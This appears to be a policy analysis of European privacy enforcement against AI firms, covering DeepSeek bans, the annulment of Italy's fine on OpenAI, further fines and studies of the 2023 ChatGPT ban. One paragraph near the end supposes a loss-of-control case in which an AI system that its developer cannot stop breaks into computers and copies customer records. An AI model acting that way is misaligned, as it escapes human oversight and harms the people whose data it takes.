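Many governments have restricted DeepSeek for a different reason. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries barred it from official devices, as did Australia, Taiwan and several US states, including New York and Texas, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* and The Korea Times. Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026) reported that the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

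These are security decisions about a government's own equipment. They don't require a finding that DeepSeek broke privacy law, they leave the public free to use it, and they would probably have happened without the Garante. China's foreign ministry treated the Korean suspension, a privacy measure, as a security decision too, and responded by urging countries not to stretch the concept of security or politicise technology.

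### What a block cannot reach

People can get around a national block on a website or app store by using a virtual private network, which disguises their location. A bigger limitation is that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numerical settings that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a model, and other companies can build services on it. A regulator's order to DeepSeek doesn't affect those copies.

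This partly helps users' privacy, because someone who runs the model on their own computer sends no prompts to China. That removes the problem that most concerned regulators in Berlin and Seoul. In March 2025, while the app was still suspended, the chair of the Korean commission said companies' use of open-source models should be encouraged, provided the authorities watched for security problems, Asia Business Daily reported. The newspaper included DeepSeek's model among its examples.

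Blocking the service does not help people whose personal data was used in training. The Garante asked DeepSeek where its data came from and banned the service without getting an answer, and the main Korean findings concerned the app's users. OpenAI had told the Canadian authorities that it could not remove a person from a trained model. Removal is even harder when the weights are published, because every copy would have to be deleted or retrained, as the Berlin authority noted in its annual report. The authority concluded that a person's objection has to take effect before training begins.

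## The annulled fine and the limits of governing AI through privacy law

A ban or a negotiated suspension can change what a company does next, but it does not settle whether the company broke the law. The Garante tried to settle that question for ChatGPT on 2 November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. It made five findings:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023;
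- it could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started using people's data;
- its privacy policy told people too little;
- it had no system for checking users' ages;
- it had not properly carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision. Colla accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the case belonged to Ireland, and did not examine the rest.

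### Why the Garante lost

The Garante opened its sanctions procedure on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, on 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante imposed the fine almost nine months after that. It could hardly have finished in 20 days, since OpenAI had a right to reply and used it in March and April. The Garante had lost time earlier, when it waited until October 2023 to send its next set of questions after OpenAI answered the first in May.

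In court, the Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that ended before 15 February 2024, such as a missed deadline for reporting a data breach, because OpenAI had no lead authority at the time. The Garante had sent Ireland the documents on infringements it considered ongoing and kept the rest.

Colla rejected this distinction. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that acquires an EU establishment during a case, so she relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which is not binding but which she treated as authoritative guidance. In it, the EDPB concluded that any pending case moves to the authority of the country where the new establishment is, and that only a final decision fixes which authority is competent.

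The EDPB had written that the problem "mainly" concerned continuing or repeated infringements. The Garante took this to exclude completed infringements, while Colla took it to mean only that completed ones come up less often. Colla's reading fits the word better. But in the same paragraph the EDPB explained that an establishment can change only if the infringements take place over some length of time, and a deadline missed in March 2023 does not fit that description well. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had also mentioned only continuing infringements when it noted that pending cases should go to the lead authority.

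Colla's practical arguments are more convincing. If competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the substance of a case to determine which authority could handle it. A case could also be split between two authorities, as this one was. Other national authorities had meanwhile handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

### A case that may belong to nobody

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the Grenoble law professor Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Monga object that Colla took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could decide it. They argue that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, no authority in the EU can now punish what OpenAI did during the launch. That would be odd, because the EDPB chose the final decision as the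 cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself in charge.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), writing that the case file "merely changes hands" and that the Irish authority will presumably deal with the alleged infringements. This fits the EDPB's opinion better, since there would be little point in transferring a case to an authority that could not decide it. Christakis and Monga could answer that the transfer makes sense for ongoing infringements. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because an Italian judge cannot make the Irish authority pursue events from 2022 and 2023.

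The ruling may also affect cases that are still open. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek had an EU establishment recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine and all the other pending ones would be invalid. Italy's block on DeepSeek might be harder to undo if a court accepted it as a final decision, even though the Garante had left its investigation open.

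PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes this as a sequence that any foreign developer could repeat by launching without an EU office, putting up with the emergency orders, and then setting up in a convenient country before any case ends. Developers do have an incentive to do this, but the establishment must be genuine, and OpenAI's Irish company existed for almost eleven months before the Irish authority recognised it. A subsidiary also gives European regulators staff and assets within reach, which the Berlin authority lacked when it considered fining DeepSeek.

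The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. In March 2026 it was still waiting for Colla's reasoning and had not decided whether to appeal. The reasoning came out on 28 May, and in June PPC Land still described an appeal only as a possibility. There appears to be no public report of an appeal since. An appeal would matter beyond the €15 million fine, because a supreme court generally has to refer an unclear question of EU law to the Court of Justice, whose answer would bind every member state.

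### What a national authority can still do

The Garante can still impose an emergency ban after the ruling, but its power to do so is weaker. Colla noted that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, even if the company has a lead authority elsewhere. But these measures apply only on the authority's own territory and last three months at most, and the authority has to go to the EDPB for anything longer. If the Garante banned ChatGPT today, it would have much less time to bargain with OpenAI than it had under the open-ended order of 2023.

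If a developer has no EU establishment, the Garante can still do everything it did in 2023, and it can also impose a fine. In July 2026, it fined Character Technologies, the US owner of Character.AI, €158,000. Character.AI's users, some of them minors, chat with AI-generated characters. Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures* mentions poor information for users, inadequate protection of minors, and delays in assessing the risks to people's data and in appointing an EU representative. The Garante had opened the case on its own initiative.

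Italy could probably act alone against Character Technologies because the Garante appears to have treated the company as having no establishment in the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* (2026) lists Article 27(1) of the GDPR among the provisions the company breached, because it appointed a representative too late. That article applies only to companies without an EU establishment, so the Garante must have considered Character Technologies to be one. Appointing a representative would not have moved the case to another country, since a representative is only a contact point and does not count as an establishment.

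The penalty is legally sound but small, about 1% of the fine the Garante had tried to impose on OpenAI. It also took almost 20 months, from November 2024 to July 2026. By Colla's reasoning, the company could have removed the case from Italy's jurisdiction at any point in that period by having an establishment recognised in another member state.

The Garante's main weakness in such cases is now its slowness, which Italian law does little to discourage. imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) summarises three recent rulings in which the Court of Cassation confirmed that the Garante has 120 days to notify a company of its alleged violations after definitively establishing them. The investigation that comes first has no fixed time limit, though it must not drag on without reason. After the notification, only a general limit of five years from the violation applies.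 These rules protect the Garante's fines on Italian companies, but they also give a foreign developer time to set up in Dublin.

The Garante has another way to reach companies based in Ireland. In November 2026 it fined Meta's Irish company €805 million because the Facebook app had accessed photos and videos on Italians' Android phones without their consent. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the Garante relied on Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code, which requires informed consent to access information stored on a phone. This article implements a separate EU directive that the one-stop-shop does not cover, which is probably why the Garante did not have to leave the case to Ireland. The same rule could apply to AI developers when their apps read data on people's devices, but it would not help against a developer that collects its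 training data from the web.

### What the ban achieved and what it cost

Christakis gives the Garante more credit for its 2023 ban than for its fine. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the annulment, he calls OpenAI's new privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks concrete changes to a product with hundreds of millions of users. He also says pressure from European regulators led OpenAI to set up in Europe, and thinks OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. This overstates the regulators' influence, because OpenAI had already formed its Irish company when the Italian order came, and the one-stop-shop gave it a good reason to set up in Europe anyway.

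He is less impressed by the legal legacy. He had questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass surveillance with facial recognition. Still, he found the Garante's main findings hard to dispute. After the fine was annulled, Europe had no final decision on whether OpenAI had launched ChatGPT lawfully, and other companies could not learn from the case what the rules require. The Garante's fines on the companies behind Replika and Character.AI only partly fill this gap.

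Large privacy fines are generally vulnerable to legal challenge, whether or not they involve AI. Days before the annulment of the Garante's fine, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It largely agreed that the company had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault. According to PPC Land, regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled or is being contested. A regulator that relies on changing a company's behaviour quickly, as the Garante did in 2023, is much less exposed to this problem.

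Early critics called the ban thinly reasoned, or an overreaction. The emergency order did give little reasoning, but it was provisional, and the Garante set out its case far more fully in the 2024 decision. Whether it overreacted depends partly on how much harm the ban did, which economists have tried to measure. Because the ban came suddenly and affected one country, they could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after it began. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban.

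Two of the studies follow programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that Italian users were less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban but quickly recovered, and that their total activity showed no systematic change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) separates developers by experience and finds that the experienced ones produced about as much as before, apart from a slight drop in routine work such as debugging.

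A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), also looks at what happened after ChatGPT came back. It compares the weekly activity of Italian developers with that of developers in France and Portugal, covering productivity, knowledge sharing and learning. It warns that the mix of users may differ between the countries, which could distort the comparison. It also had to rely on the locations people gave in their GitHub profiles.

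The effect looks much larger on the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of lost output because ChatGPT was four months old and was unavailable for four weeks, and share prices also reflect investors' fears of a permanent ban or stricter rules for other AI tools.

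The same researchers have better evidence about financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms. Comparing analysts who cover the same firm rules out many other explanations, but issuing fewer forecasts does not necessarily mean the forecasts were worse.

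The ban's harm to programmers, at least, seems to have been small and short-lived. That weakens the claim that the regulator overreacted but does not refute it, because these studies do not measure the value of the privacy notices and opt-outs that the ban produced.

### Ireland's way of stopping training

Critics have often called Ireland's Data Protection Commission slow and lenient. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, calculated that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued against major companies. Yet in 2024 the commission twice stopped a company from training on people's data, which the Garante had not managed to do with ChatGPT.

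The first company was Meta, which planned to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It agreed to pause in June 2024 after intensive talks with the authority. During the pause, the authority asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models and personal data, which the EDPB adopted that December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the new plan bore little resemblance to the original.

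X was less cooperative, and in August 2024 the Irish authority asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop it from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. No lead authority had sought such an order against an AI company before. X then agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

This is better for the people whose data is at stake than blocking a finished chatbot, because removing someone's data from a trained model is extremely difficult. But the Irish authority had advantages that the Garante lacked in 2023. Both companies had their EU establishment in Ireland and were using posts from their own platforms, so the authority could identify the data and tell the company not to use it. A developer that gathers text from the whole web may not announce its plans, and a regulator may learn of the training only when the product comes out.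 The Irish cases ended in agreements, so, like the Italian case, they did not settle whether such training is legal.

### What privacy law can reach in frontier AI

Privacy law lets regulators oversee several aspects of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They can ask where training data came from, require a developer to explain how it uses the data, and make it honour objections to that use. They can act on false statements about real people, although OpenAI's difficulty in correcting such statements shows how hard compliance is. They can also demand better protection for children, as the Garante did with Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI.

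Privacy regulators' powers depend on personal data, and some of the most serious risks from AI have little to do with it. A model that can find weaknesses in computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon could have learned this from software manuals and scientific papers. A developer could remove every name from its training data, satisfy every privacy regulator, and produce an equally dangerous model.

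The same applies to loss of control, where an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend and the developer cannot easily stop it. If such a system broke into a company's computers and copied customer records, privacy law would apply only after the damage was done, and the attacked company would probably have the first duty to report the breach.

One argument for using privacy law anyway is that the GDPR already requires a company to assess high risks to people's rights before it starts processing their data, a duty that Character Technologies fulfilled late. A regulator could read "rights" broadly and ask about safety too. But the company writes this assessment itself, and it covers a particular use of personal data. Privacy authorities also have no special expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities.

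The other argument is that a processing ban can take a whole service offline, whatever the legal reason for it. In an emergency this could provide time to respond, and few other European laws offered anything as fast in 2023. But the regulator must still find a privacy violation, and must lift the ban once the company has fixed it. ChatGPT returned to Italy with new notices and forms but the same model. A national ban also doesn't stop a developer from using a model internally or running it for customers in other countries.

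The EU now regulates general-purpose AI models through a separate law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply to the models whether or not personal data is involved. The Commission holds them for the whole EU, so a developer cannot avoid them by choosing where to open an office.

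The EU is reconsidering its privacy rules for AI through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that simplifies the AI Act became law in July 2026, according to Orlando and Zampone (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*. The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR to redefine personal data and to give developers firmer grounds for relying on legitimate interest when they train AI. Those changes were still under negotiation in June. They would make it harder to argue that training on web data has no legal basis. But the Garante's narrower complaint was that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it began, and a developer could still make that mistake under the new rules.
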